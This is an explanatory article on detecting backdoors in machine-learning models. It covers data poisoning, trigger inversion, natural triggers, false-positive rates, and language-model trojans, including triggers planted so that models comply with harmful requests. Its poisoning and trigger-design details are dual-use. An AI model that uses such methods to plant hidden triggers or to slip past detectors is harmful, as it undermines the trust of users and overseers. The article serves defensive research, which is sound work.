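# Telling backdoor triggers from adversarial perturbations by fine-tuning sensitivity, and false positives in backdoor detection

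## Adversarial perturbations, backdoor triggers and what a detector must decide

Backdoor detection means checking whether someone has hidden unwanted behaviour in a trained machine-learning model. A backdoored model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose. Anyone who uses a model that someone else trained runs this risk. Users often download a finished model or pay another company to train one because training a large neural network takes so much computation.

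Many detectors search for a small input change that forces the suspect model to give a particular output, and treat finding one as a sign of a backdoor. Clean models are also vulnerable to such changes, known as adversarial perturbations, so the search raises false alarms. Lie Detector, a 2025 method, tries to identify these false alarms by training the suspect model a little further on clean data. It classifies the model as backdoored if the input change then loses much of its effect. How well this test works depends on the similarities and differences between backdoor triggers and adversarial perturbations.

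A neural network that sorts photographs of German traffic signs into 43 classes can illustrate most of the definitions. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first search for triggers, used such a network. The network takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and an untampered version classified 96.83% of test images correctly.

### Small changes that fool an untampered model

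Write f(x) for the class that the model gives to an image x. An adversarial perturbation is a small change d to the pixel values that makes the model give a different class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, make "small" exact by taking the smallest such change:

minimise ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. The classifier divides the space of all possible images into 43 regions, one for each class, and the smallest d is the shortest line from x to the nearest border. For a linear model with two classes, where the sign of w·x + b decides the class, this line is d = −(w·x + b)w / ‖w‖². A neural network has curved borders, so the DeepFool algorithm treats them as flat near the current image, steps to the flat border, and repeats until the class changes. For GoogLeNet, which sorts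 photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, d was on average only about 0.2% as long as the image itself.

An attacker may also want one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. The condition then becomes f(x + d) = t for a chosen class t. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a targeted attack, and calls an attack untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

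A perturbation computed for one photograph of a stop sign will usually do nothing to the next photograph. There are exceptions, though, and they matter a good deal for backdoor detection. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single d that works on most images at once. Their definition has two conditions:

‖d‖ ≤ ξ, and f(x + d) ≠ f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ

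ξ caps the size of the change, and δ is the share of images on which the change may fail to fool the model. Their algorithm goes through a sample of images one by one. Whenever the current d fails to fool the model on an image, it adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back under the cap.

They tried this on six ImageNet networks that nobody had tampered with, changing each pixel value by at most 10, when the largest value in an average image is about 250. The perturbations changed the predicted class of between 77.8% and 93.7% of images that the algorithm had not used. Each network had many such perturbations, since reshuffling the sample produced a new d almost at right angles to the old one. Although the algorithm doesn't target a particular class, the wrong predictions on GoogLeNet were concentrated in a few dominant classes. A perturbation that sends most images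 to a few classes does nearly the same thing as a trigger.

### Patterns that somebody planted

The standard way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced. To poison the sign classifier, the attacker picks a target class and a pattern, here a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. They stamp the square on a share of the training images, relabel those images as the target class, and train the network as usual on the stamped and untouched images together. Because the square is the one thing that all the falsely labelled images share, the network learns to predict the target class when the square is present.

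Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data. Their backdoored sign classifier put 97.4% of test images stamped with the trigger in the target class. It still classified 96.51% of clean images correctly, a third of a percentage point less than the untampered version, so a buyer who checked only accuracy on clean images would not notice the backdoor. Physical triggers also work. When Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in that network that became active only when the trigger was in the image.

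Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give the ideal case as a formula. If F is the clean model and R the output the attacker wants, the backdoored model G satisfies

G(x) = F(x) when x has no trigger, and G(x) = R when it has one

Real backdoors only approximate this, as the 97.4% shows. Attackers can also plant them without falsely labelled data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, lists malicious training code and direct edits to the model's weights as alternatives. It also describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker stamps training images but leaves their labels correct.

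### How the two differ

| | Adversarial perturbation | Universal adversarial perturbation | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weakness comes from | ordinary training | ordinary training | an attacker |
| When the attacker acts | when the model is in use | when the model is in use | before the model is in use, and usually again during use |
| Does the attacker change the model? | no | no | yes |
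| Does one pattern serve all inputs? | no | most of them | usually |

Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks on the grounds that an adversarial change works on only one image and requires no change to the model. The first distinction doesn't hold for universal perturbations, which work on many images. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, complain that the backdoor literature mostly ignores this connection between backdoors and universal perturbations. In their view, an ordinary pixel-pattern backdoor achieves the same thing as a universal perturbation but demands more of the attacker, who needs access to the model as well as the input.

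Universality also fails as a criterion because not every backdoor has a universal trigger. Li and colleagues describe "partial" backdoors, whose trigger works only on images of one class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built backdoors that respond to something already present in an input, such as a name in a film review, so nobody has to add a pattern.

Size is a better clue. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor in an ImageNet model with a single-pixel trigger, and they count small patterns among the real advantages of backdoors over universal perturbations. But the difference in size is only one of degree. The only difference that holds in every case is that somebody made the model respond to the planted trigger. A detector normally has only the finished model and must infer from it whether anyone did so.

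### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion is the search, by optimisation, for an input pattern that forces a chosen output. Neural Cleanse describes any pattern that one might stamp on an image x with two ingredients, a mask m and a pattern p:

x' = m*p + (1 − m)*x

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The pattern p is a colour image, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel; where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was; and values in between blend the two. For the planted white square, m is 1 on sixteen pixels and 0 everywhere else.

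The defender knows neither m nor p, nor which class the attacker chose. So they pick a class t, take a set of clean images, and solve

minimise loss(f(x'), t) + λ|m| over m and p

The loss is large when the model puts the stamped images in a class other than t. The second term penalizes the trigger's size, where |m| is the sum of the mask values and λ sets how heavily size counts. Without this penalty the problem would be trivial, because setting m to 1 everywhere would allow a picture of a class-t sign to replace every image. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images, once stamped, still end up in class t. The search produces a candidate trigger for that class and its size.

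The defender then repeats the search for all 43 classes. If one of them is the target of a backdoor, its candidate should be unusually small, because the planted trigger is itself a small pattern that works. This assumes that the attacker chose a small trigger to avoid notice, an assumption also stated in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025).

To decide which sizes are unusually small, Neural Cleanse computes the median of the 43 sizes and each size's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 estimates the standard deviation of normally distributed sizes, and a few outliers don't distort the estimate. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median, divided by the scaled MAD. The rule flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its size is below the median.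 Suppose the median size is 64 and the scaled MAD is 13. A class with a candidate of size 16 has an index of (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7, so the rule flags it. The rule also flags any other class with a candidate smaller than 38.

All six backdoored models in the original experiments had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. That is encouraging, but two of the six shared a clean original, so the rule was tested on only five different clean models. The threshold is also a weak safeguard against false positives. Wang and colleagues note that a point with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. But if sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the cut-off by chance, and more than half of all clean models with 43 classes would contain at least one such class (taking the classes as independent).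 The clean models in the experiments did better than this, so their sizes presumably follow some other distribution, and only tests on many clean models can show how often the rule wrongly flags one.

### Three questions under one name

People use "backdoor detection" for work on at least three questions, and a good answer to one may be no answer to another.

Before putting the sign classifier into a car, a buyer wants to know whether it is backdoored. Neural Cleanse's outlier rule and the fine-tuning test both give a yes-or-no answer. NIST also describes methods that inspect the model without reconstructing any trigger. One of them trains a second network to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which requires thousands of example models.

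Some detectors check each image for a trigger while the model is running. *TED++* (2025) likens them to a firewall. STRIP, a well-known example, disturbs each incoming image in harmless ways and measures how much the predictions vary. Predictions for a clean stop sign soon vary, while those for a sign stamped with a trigger stay on the target class. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes the telltale sign as abnormally low entropy, meaning too little variety in the predictions. STRIP can be used without knowing what the trigger looks like, but it doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor, and if the model is clean, every trigger alarm is false.

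Wang and colleagues list identifying the trigger as a separate goal, since a defender who knows the trigger can filter it out or train the model to ignore it. On the sign classifier, their search returned a mask of size 14.71 in the right corner, close to the planted square's size of 16. On a face-recognition model with another type of backdoor, the planted trigger had size 3,481, while the candidate had size 311 and was in a different part of the image. Both patterns set off the same backdoor, so a candidate can be evidence of a backdoor even if it looks nothing like the trigger the attacker planted.

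Trigger inversion first searches for a possible trigger, then uses the result to judge whether the model is backdoored. Its weakness is that the search returns a candidate for every class of every model, including clean ones. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Neural Cleanse generates adversarial patches and interprets the small ones as backdoor triggers. If a small patch can make a clean model predict some class, that patch is a natural trigger, and the size rule can't distinguish it from a planted one.

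### Counting successes and false alarms

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying a pattern for which the model gives the attacker's output. If the model assigns 974 of 1,000 stamped signs to the target class, the ASR is 97.4%. The ASR measures how well a pattern works but doesn't indicate where it came from. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the candidates had an ASR above 97.5%, slightly higher than the planted triggers, as one would expect from a search that optimises for a high ASR.

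Two other rates describe the detector. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, define them for inputs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags by mistake. The same fractions make sense for models, with backdoored models in place of malicious inputs and clean models in place of benign ones. The two versions measure different things, as some invented counts show:

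| What the detector judges | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 backdoored and 50 clean models | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 stamped and 10,000 clean images, all shown to one backdoored model | 950 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 95% | 1% |

An FPR of 10% over models means that one honest supplier in ten faces a false accusation, while an FPR of 1% over images means that the car discards one ordinary road sign in a hundred. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. The second row also involves no clean model, so it cannot show how the detector would treat one.

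A third option is to count false positives per class. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse found the one infected class and wrongly flagged 23 others, a per-class FPR of 1.8%. Counted per model, the same result is a correct detection, because the model was backdoored. If those 23 classes had been flagged in a clean model, the verdict on that model would have been a false positive. Abad and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed do not discuss how a defence behaves on a clean model.

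## Why a search for triggers finds patterns nobody planted

Trigger inversion can't distinguish a natural trigger from a planted one because its objective doesn't depend on how the model came to respond to a pattern. The loss depends only on the finished model's predictions for the stamped images, and the penalty only on the size of the mask. If a planted square and a pattern that nobody planted have the same size and produce the same predictions, they get the same score, so the objective doesn't steer the search towards the planted one.

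In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined what a trigger search returns for a clean model, or for a class that no attacker chose. In practice the search always finds a pattern, although ideally it would find none. A neural network's loss has many local minima, points where no slight adjustment to the pattern lowers the loss, and the search stops when it reaches one. *TABOR* calls a pattern recovered from a clean model a "false alarm". A search on a backdoored model can return an "incorrect trigger", which either forces a class the attacker did not choose or forces the attacker's class while hardly overlapping the planted trigger.

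### Four kinds of candidate

These two terms describe the model and class in which a candidate turned up, but not why it works. There are at least four possible reasons:

| Candidate | Why it forces the class | Term in TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | an attacker trained the model to respond to it | none, since this is the correct result |
| Distorted planted trigger | it sets off the same backdoor | none if it overlaps the planted trigger, otherwise "incorrect trigger" |
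| Natural trigger made of class features | it contains something the model associates with the class | "false alarm" in a clean model, "incorrect trigger" in a backdoored one |
| Noise-like universal perturbation | it pushes most images over a border between classes | the same |

Searches often return a distorted version of the planted trigger. When Guo and colleagues searched a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, they recovered a pattern that covered the trigger and extended well beyond it, although the extra pixels contributed little. Backdoors tolerate some kinds of distortion better than others. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut its ASR from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its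 grey pixels also weakened it sharply, but brightening them made no difference, so a search could return a brighter square that works just as well.

Some patterns activate a backdoor without resembling its trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over clean images and over images stamped with the trigger, and called the difference the "backdoor direction". They then searched for small changes to an image that both produce the target class and move the activations in this direction. An ordinary targeted attack that ignores this direction could also move the activations the same way. The resulting change is an adversarial perturbation, because someone found it by analysing a finished model, but it works through a planted backdoor. However, they computed each change for a single image, whereas trigger inversion looks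 for one pattern that works on all images.

Some natural triggers are made of features of the target class. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a search that returns an aeroplane's wings when the target class is "airplane". Wings are real evidence for that class, so the model's response to them is partly correct. In a backdoored model, the search may return the wings instead of the planted trigger if they take up less of the image. Xu and colleagues think this is why Neural Cleanse missed 7 of their 100 backdoored CIFAR-10 models.

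Guo and colleagues collected false alarms and incorrect triggers from their sign classifiers, and most were easy to recognise. Some were specks scattered over the whole image, as expected of a universal perturbation, and others were very large. A third group was compact and reasonably sized but sat on top of the sign. Such a pattern can change the prediction just by hiding what the model needs to recognise.

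TABOR adds a penalty to the search for each of these faults. To catch patterns that hide the sign, for example, it blanks out the area under the mask and checks that the model still recognises what is left. A fourth penalty trims pixels that the pattern doesn't need. In the experiments, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged a clean sign classifier. TABOR cleared that model and a clean ImageNet model, but two clean models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate reliably. The penalties are also based on the assumption that an attacker would use a simple shape or symbol in the corner of the image. A natural trigger that is small, compact and doesn't cover the main object passes all of them.

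### Natural triggers in ordinary models

Guo and colleagues set natural triggers aside, citing earlier work that describes them as fragile, with low success rates. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found many without these weaknesses. They tested whether patterns from 20 published types of backdoor attack already worked in 56 downloaded models that nobody had poisoned: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and 2 models that analyse computer code. They found 315 natural triggers in total, with at least one in every model.

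They counted a pattern only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same type, using a size measure suited to that type, such as the number of changed pixels for a patch. The table gives the patterns' success rates for 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. Each model's rate is the highest among the five or six target classes they tried. Random guessing would put 10% of images in the target class.

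| Type of pattern | Average ASR | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Small fixed patch | 88.3% | 75.9%, 95.5% |
| Patch that changes shape and place with the image | 83.6% | 59.1%, 98.0% |
| A few pixels chosen to suit each image | 57.7% | 37.5%, 82.1% |
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9%, 100% |
| Slight warping (the WaNet attack) | 31.5% | 18.9%, 46.4% |
| Faint noise that encodes a string | 95.5% | 73.5%, 99.6% |
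| Transparent overlay | 86.4% | 61.3%, 99.9% |
| Simulated reflection in glass | 79.7% | 60.5%, 91.9% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% | 39.3%, 86.3% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5%, 94.4% |
| Sunrise colouring | 89.8% | 74.1%, 98.1% |

The rates for patches are more worrying than those for replacing half of an image with part of another, which will confuse any classifier and might make a person hesitate too. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one clean ImageNet model classify 93.8% of 50,000 test images as the target class. This natural trigger was smaller than the planted patch Tao and colleagues compared it with, which covered 4.6%. Neural Cleanse's assumption that a planted trigger is unusually small therefore does not prevent a false positive here.

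Warping is the exception. Tao and colleagues conclude that it has no natural counterpart and suggest that such distortions don't occur in real photographs. If so, a warp that makes a model predict one class is better evidence of tampering than a patch that does the same.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports natural triggers in other clean image models. The recovered patterns had an attack success rate of 81.4% on handwritten digits, 73.7% on German traffic signs and 90.5% on faces. In each model, the patterns consistently favoured one class.

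Text classifiers are at least as vulnerable. Tao and colleagues found that adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed a clean model's classification from positive to negative for 90% of them. All 14 text models had a natural trigger of at most ten words with an ASR above 80%. On a set of news articles with four topics, two to six words gave an ASR above 90%. For the two models that analyse code, five added instructions gave an ASR above 80%.

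Tao and colleagues trace natural triggers mainly to the training data. They constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five other models with different architectures. Most of the triggers kept an attack success rate above 70%. The models were all trained on the same data, so they had probably learned the same misleading shortcuts from it. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) gives the same explanation for models of program code, where the triggers exploit unintended correlations that the model learned from clean data. This complicates detection, because a buyer who trains a second clean model on the same data may find the same natural trigger in both.

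The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, warns that such weaknesses can make clean models look backdoored. But natural triggers don't always produce a false positive. When Xu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 50 clean CIFAR-10 models, it flagged none of them. The candidate triggers it found had an average size of about 52, compared with about 9 in backdoored models. Neural Cleanse compares the classes within one model, so it flags a clean model if one class has a much smaller natural trigger than the others, but not if all ten classes have natural triggers of similar size.

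There is also some evidence that natural triggers behave differently from planted ones. Tao and colleagues tried STRIP, which relies on a planted trigger still determining the prediction when the defender lays other images over the input. A natural patch often didn't, presumably because its ordinary features get lost among those of the other images. In 17 of 20 models, STRIP let through at least 20% of the images carrying such a patch. Fine-pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then trains the model further on clean data, also had little effect on natural triggers. This is consistent with what Lie Detector assumes about them, though fine-pruning tests pruning and fine-tuning together rather than fine-tuning alone.

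### How a backdoor changes ordinary adversarial examples

Planting a backdoor also changes which adversarial perturbations work on a model. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, ran untargeted attacks on clean and backdoored models. A clean CIFAR-10 model classified the 10,000 adversarial examples evenly across the ten classes. Backdoored models assigned more than 40% of them to the backdoor's target class, although the attack did not use any information about which class that was. In the backdoored models, the adversarial examples also produced internal features similar to those of images stamped with the trigger. Mu and colleagues suspect that the attack tends to activate the neurons that the backdoor uses, and they derive the effect mathematically for a linear model.

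A concentration of wrong answers in a few classes does not prove that a network has a backdoor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations made a clean network assign images to a few dominant classes.

In a backdoored model, a perturbation computed for one image is also more likely to work on another. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, measure this with a "fool rate". They compute a perturbation d_j for each image x_j in a small set, add every perturbation to every image, and count how often the prediction changes:

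fool rate = share of pairs (i, j) for which f(x_i + d_j) ≠ f(x_i)

On Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the fool rate was 0.08 for both clean models and between 0.30 and 0.81 for eight backdoored ones. A high rate is easy to explain when the trigger is a fixed pattern such as a checkerboard, because an attack on any one image may rediscover something like that pattern, which then works on all the others. But the highest rate came from a trigger without a fixed pattern, which changes one pixel by an amount that depends on its original value and the image's class. Huster and Ekwedike describe this result as surprising.

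Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend* (2024), use a related effect as a detector. They train a clean reference model, compute adversarial perturbations for it, and apply them to the suspect model. Its sensitivity is the share of its accuracy that it loses:

sensitivity = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on perturbed images) / accuracy on clean images

Backdoored models were more sensitive, and a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 usually separated them from clean ones. In each of the main experiments, the detector wrongly flagged at most 6.8% of the clean models, averaged over five runs. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because Fares and Nandakumar chose the threshold that gave the fewest false positives.

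To explain the effect, they recorded the 10,000 neurons that changed most when they added the trigger to an image, and the 10,000 that changed most under an adversarial attack on the same model. The two groups overlapped more in backdoored models than in clean ones, so the attack seems to follow a path that the backdoor opened. This supports Mu and colleagues' suspicion, but it only partly explains the detector, because the detector's perturbations come from a separate clean model that has no such path.

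Xu and colleagues found that in a model with a backdoor for one class, the universal perturbation that forced this class had size 4.49, while those for the other nine classes averaged 53.76. This helps trigger inversion, because a search that knows nothing about the trigger is still likely to find the backdoor. It also means that a defender can't sort the patterns found in a backdoored model into separate "backdoor" and "adversarial" groups, because a pattern can be both.

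### When a planted trigger is also a universal perturbation

Suppose that an attacker trains a classifier to respond to faint stripes, which change no pixel by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Tao and colleagues list a published attack of this kind. In the finished model, the stripes are a small, fixed change that alters the prediction for nearly every image, so they meet both conditions in the definition of a universal adversarial perturbation, with ξ equal to 20. They are also a planted trigger, since that definition depends on the model's history rather than its behaviour. Huster and Ekwedike likewise write that models with simple triggers "essentially have a universal adversarial perturbation built into them".

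Stripes also work on many clean models. In the table above, their ASR averages 69% and reaches 86% on the most vulnerable model. A defender who recovers stripes with an ASR of 85% could therefore be looking at either a clean model or a backdoored one.

An attacker can blur the distinction further by strengthening a natural trigger, as in the Trojan Attack described by Guo and colleagues. The attacker finds a natural trigger in a clean model, reconstructs plausible inputs from the model, stamps them with the trigger, and retrains the model on them to strengthen its response. Suppose the trigger worked on 60% of images before the retraining and works on 98% afterwards. Someone has tampered with this model, so it is backdoored and a detector should flag it. But a test that looks for signs of tampering can rely only on the increase of 38 percentage points, because the rest of the trigger's effect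 was already there.

The attacker could also use the 60% pattern without modifying the model. A buyer would then face a real attack on a clean model. Flagging that model would correctly warn the buyer of the danger, but it would also wrongly imply that the supplier had planted a backdoor.

For this reason Tao and colleagues define a "backdoor vulnerability" without reference to its origin. The model must be accurate on normal inputs, a single transformation must make it assign the wrong class to most inputs, and people must still recognise the transformed inputs correctly. Under this definition, a natural trigger in a clean model is a true positive. That is reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether the model is safe to use. Natural triggers are false alarms only for a buyer who wants to know whether the supplier is honest, and the definition doesn't help that buyer.

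### Language models and "Respond Spanish:"

In an image classifier, any pattern that forces a class is at least a defect, but people want language models to respond to particular phrases in particular ways. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of a prompt that begins with "Respond Spanish:", which makes the model answer in Spanish no matter what text follows. They say this is mechanistically more or less a backdoor, since a short string controls the output for almost any input. Nobody objects to it because it isn't malicious.

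The Spanish example also shows that a backdoor can't be defined only as behaviour somebody deliberately put into a model. Developers deliberately train models to follow instructions, including instructions about language, but the behaviour in this example is neither concealed nor harmful. A search that measures only how well a string controls the output can't detect concealment or harm. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. Otherwise, a search will turn up a practically endless number of harmless strings.

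A public competition had already shown that knowing the attacker's goal is not enough to find the trigger. For the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in Pythia, an openly available language model. Each trigger made the model produce one of 100 target strings, with ten triggers per string. Participants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and its results.

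The organisers used two scores, both between 0 and 1. One measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when given a participant's proposed trigger. The other, called recall, took the proposal most similar to each planted trigger, scored the similarity by shared sequences of words, and averaged the results. Maloyan and colleagues found that high scores were much easier to achieve on the first measure. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly what one gets by sampling random sentences that resemble the known triggers. Participants could find strings that produced the target, but these were mostly "unintended triggers", which nobody had planted.

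*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026), a later account of experiments on the challenge, reports a best recall of about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sampling. Three standard search methods did worse than random sampling, with recalls between 0.105 and 0.131. The searches therefore rarely recovered the planted strings. Because all the models in the competition had planted triggers, these results don't show how often a clean language model would look backdoored.

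Hughes and colleagues found the same problem in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They planted triggers that made the models comply with harmful requests, then tested about 12,000 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words) as possible triggers. In most models the planted token had a high ASR, but so did many others. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. The poisoning had apparently made the models easier to manipulate in general, much as Fares and Nandakumar found for image classifiers.

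A standard method that optimises the prompt step by step also found strings that made the models comply, but it never recovered the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues recovered the trigger 42% of the time with a scan that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing harmful requests. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual kind of search but adds a separate verification stage. This stage rephrases the prompts without changing their meaning and applies other specially designed changes to tell planted triggers from adversarial strings that have a similar effect.

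## Whether planted triggers can be told apart in principle

A definition of "backdoor" can refer to how a model behaves or to how it came to behave that way. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), which studies backdoors planted through hardware faults, gives a formula of the first kind. A model f has a backdoor if

f(x) = y and f(x + Δx) = ỹ

where y is the correct class, ỹ is the class the attacker wants and Δx is the trigger. Apart from the letters, this is the condition for a targeted adversarial perturbation. Like Tao and colleagues' "backdoor vulnerability", it covers clean models with natural triggers. A definition by origin adds the requirement that somebody put the behaviour there.

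Whether backdoors are defined by origin or by behaviour can greatly change a detector's score. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of the TrojAI competition had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from injected ones. If a scanner flagged all of these models, about 220, and no other clean ones, its false-positive rate would be 40% under the definition by origin and zero under the definition by behaviour. *EX-RAY* argues for distinguishing natural from injected backdoors because natural ones are inevitable, and users who know that a backdoor is natural can still use the model with some care.

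### Two training runs, one set of weights

Suppose a company trains a classifier on photographs of vehicles. All the truck photographs come from a dealer who watermarks the corner of every picture, and no other photographs have the mark. The classifier learns to associate the watermark with trucks, so pasting it onto a picture of a bicycle makes the classifier predict "truck", even though nobody intended this.

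A second company has the same photographs without the watermark. An employee who wants to control the finished model adds the dealer's watermark to every photograph of a truck. The labels are still correct, so this is clean-label poisoning. The two training sets are now identical, so if both companies use the same code and the same random numbers, they end up with identical weights.

A detector that receives identical weights must give identical verdicts, or the same probability of each verdict if it makes random choices. Flagging both models would be a false positive for the first company's model, and clearing both would miss the second company's backdoor. Fine-tuning doesn't help, because the same fine-tuning would change both models in the same way and lower the watermark's ASR by the same amount in each. Under the behavioural definition, both models have a backdoor, so there is nothing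 to tell apart. Under the definition by origin, only evidence from outside the model, such as the dealer's original files, can distinguish them.

Exact coincidences like this must be very rare. But an attack and an accident that produce similar weights will still be hard for a detector to tell apart, so the difficulty of detection depends on how closely real attacks can resemble accidents.

### Triggers as features

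Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the resemblance can be complete. Their defender searches the training set for poisoned examples, which is easier than working from the finished model alone. The argument has four premises.

1. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears". "Contains the trigger" is also such a property, so every trigger is a feature.
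2. An attacker can use a feature that already occurs in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to other photographs then pushed the trained model's predictions towards "cat".
3. Some features are natural triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".
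4. To single out the planted feature as abnormal, a defender needs a description of normal data. Classical methods for contaminated data assume one, for example that the clean values follow a roughly normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

They conclude that a defender who assumes nothing about the data or the attack can't distinguish triggers from features. Their premises support this, but show only that some triggers look like natural features. A white square that appears only on falsely labelled images is much stranger than a cat in a hat, and a defender who is willing to assume false labels can use that difference to tell them apart.

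Khaddaj and colleagues accept that such assumptions can work, and say that every existing defence relies on some. Neural Cleanse, for instance, assumes that the trigger is small, and the hat is not. Other defences assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal features, but attackers have found ways to prevent this.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when exactly k training images have that feature. "Output" here means the margin by which the model favours the label recorded in the dataset. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

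s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If p training images contain the trigger, the assumption is that its strength at a chosen fraction of p exceeds that of every other feature occurring in p images by some fixed amount. One argument for this is that a model trained without poisoned images should respond weakly to the trigger, while one trained on all p should respond strongly, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. The other is that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to pick out the planted one. Under this second argument, the defender looks for the most effective trigger, whoever made it, so the trigger's origin largely stops mattering.

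To test the assumption, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and trained 100,000 models for each, usually on random halves of the data. In seven cases, a poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, the figure was only 60.9% (chance is 50%). A random half of that dataset contained so many poisoned images that the response had levelled off, so adding one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data raised the figure to 99.3%, because the steep rise occurred at a smaller k than the first attempt had examined.

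All eight datasets were poisoned. A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, so this method can clean a poisoned dataset but can't be used to tell whether a dataset is poisoned.

### A no-free-lunch theorem

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, start from the buyer's position instead. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean training examples, each an image with its label, and let P_b be the distribution of poisoned ones. With equal probability, either all N training examples come from P₀, or each comes from P_b with probability γ and otherwise from P₀. The detector receives the trained weights and M further clean examples, and must determine which of the two cases occurred.

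The detector's risk is its probability of giving a wrong answer, which equals the average of its false-positive rate and its miss rate. Backdoors are defined here purely by origin, so a model counts as backdoored if some of its data came from P_b, however it behaves.

The detector doesn't know P₀ or P_b, so Pichler and colleagues require its risk to be at most α for every pair of distributions that satisfies

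TV(P₀, P_b) ≥ 1 − β

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With β = 0.001, the distributions of clean and poisoned examples hardly overlap, which should make detection easy.

Even so, if the number of possible examples is infinite and β is above 0, no detector can guarantee a risk below 1/2, the risk of a coin toss. This holds even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly. The proof uses K possible examples that are all equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks a small share of them at random and draws poisoned examples only from that share. When K is enormous, the training set almost certainly contains no repeats, and without repeats the poisoned draws look exactly like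 clean ones.

For a finite number of possible examples |X|, the "alphabet size", repeats do occur in a large enough training set. When |X| is large, the theorem's lower bound on N is roughly

N ≥ √(β |X| ln(1/(2α)))

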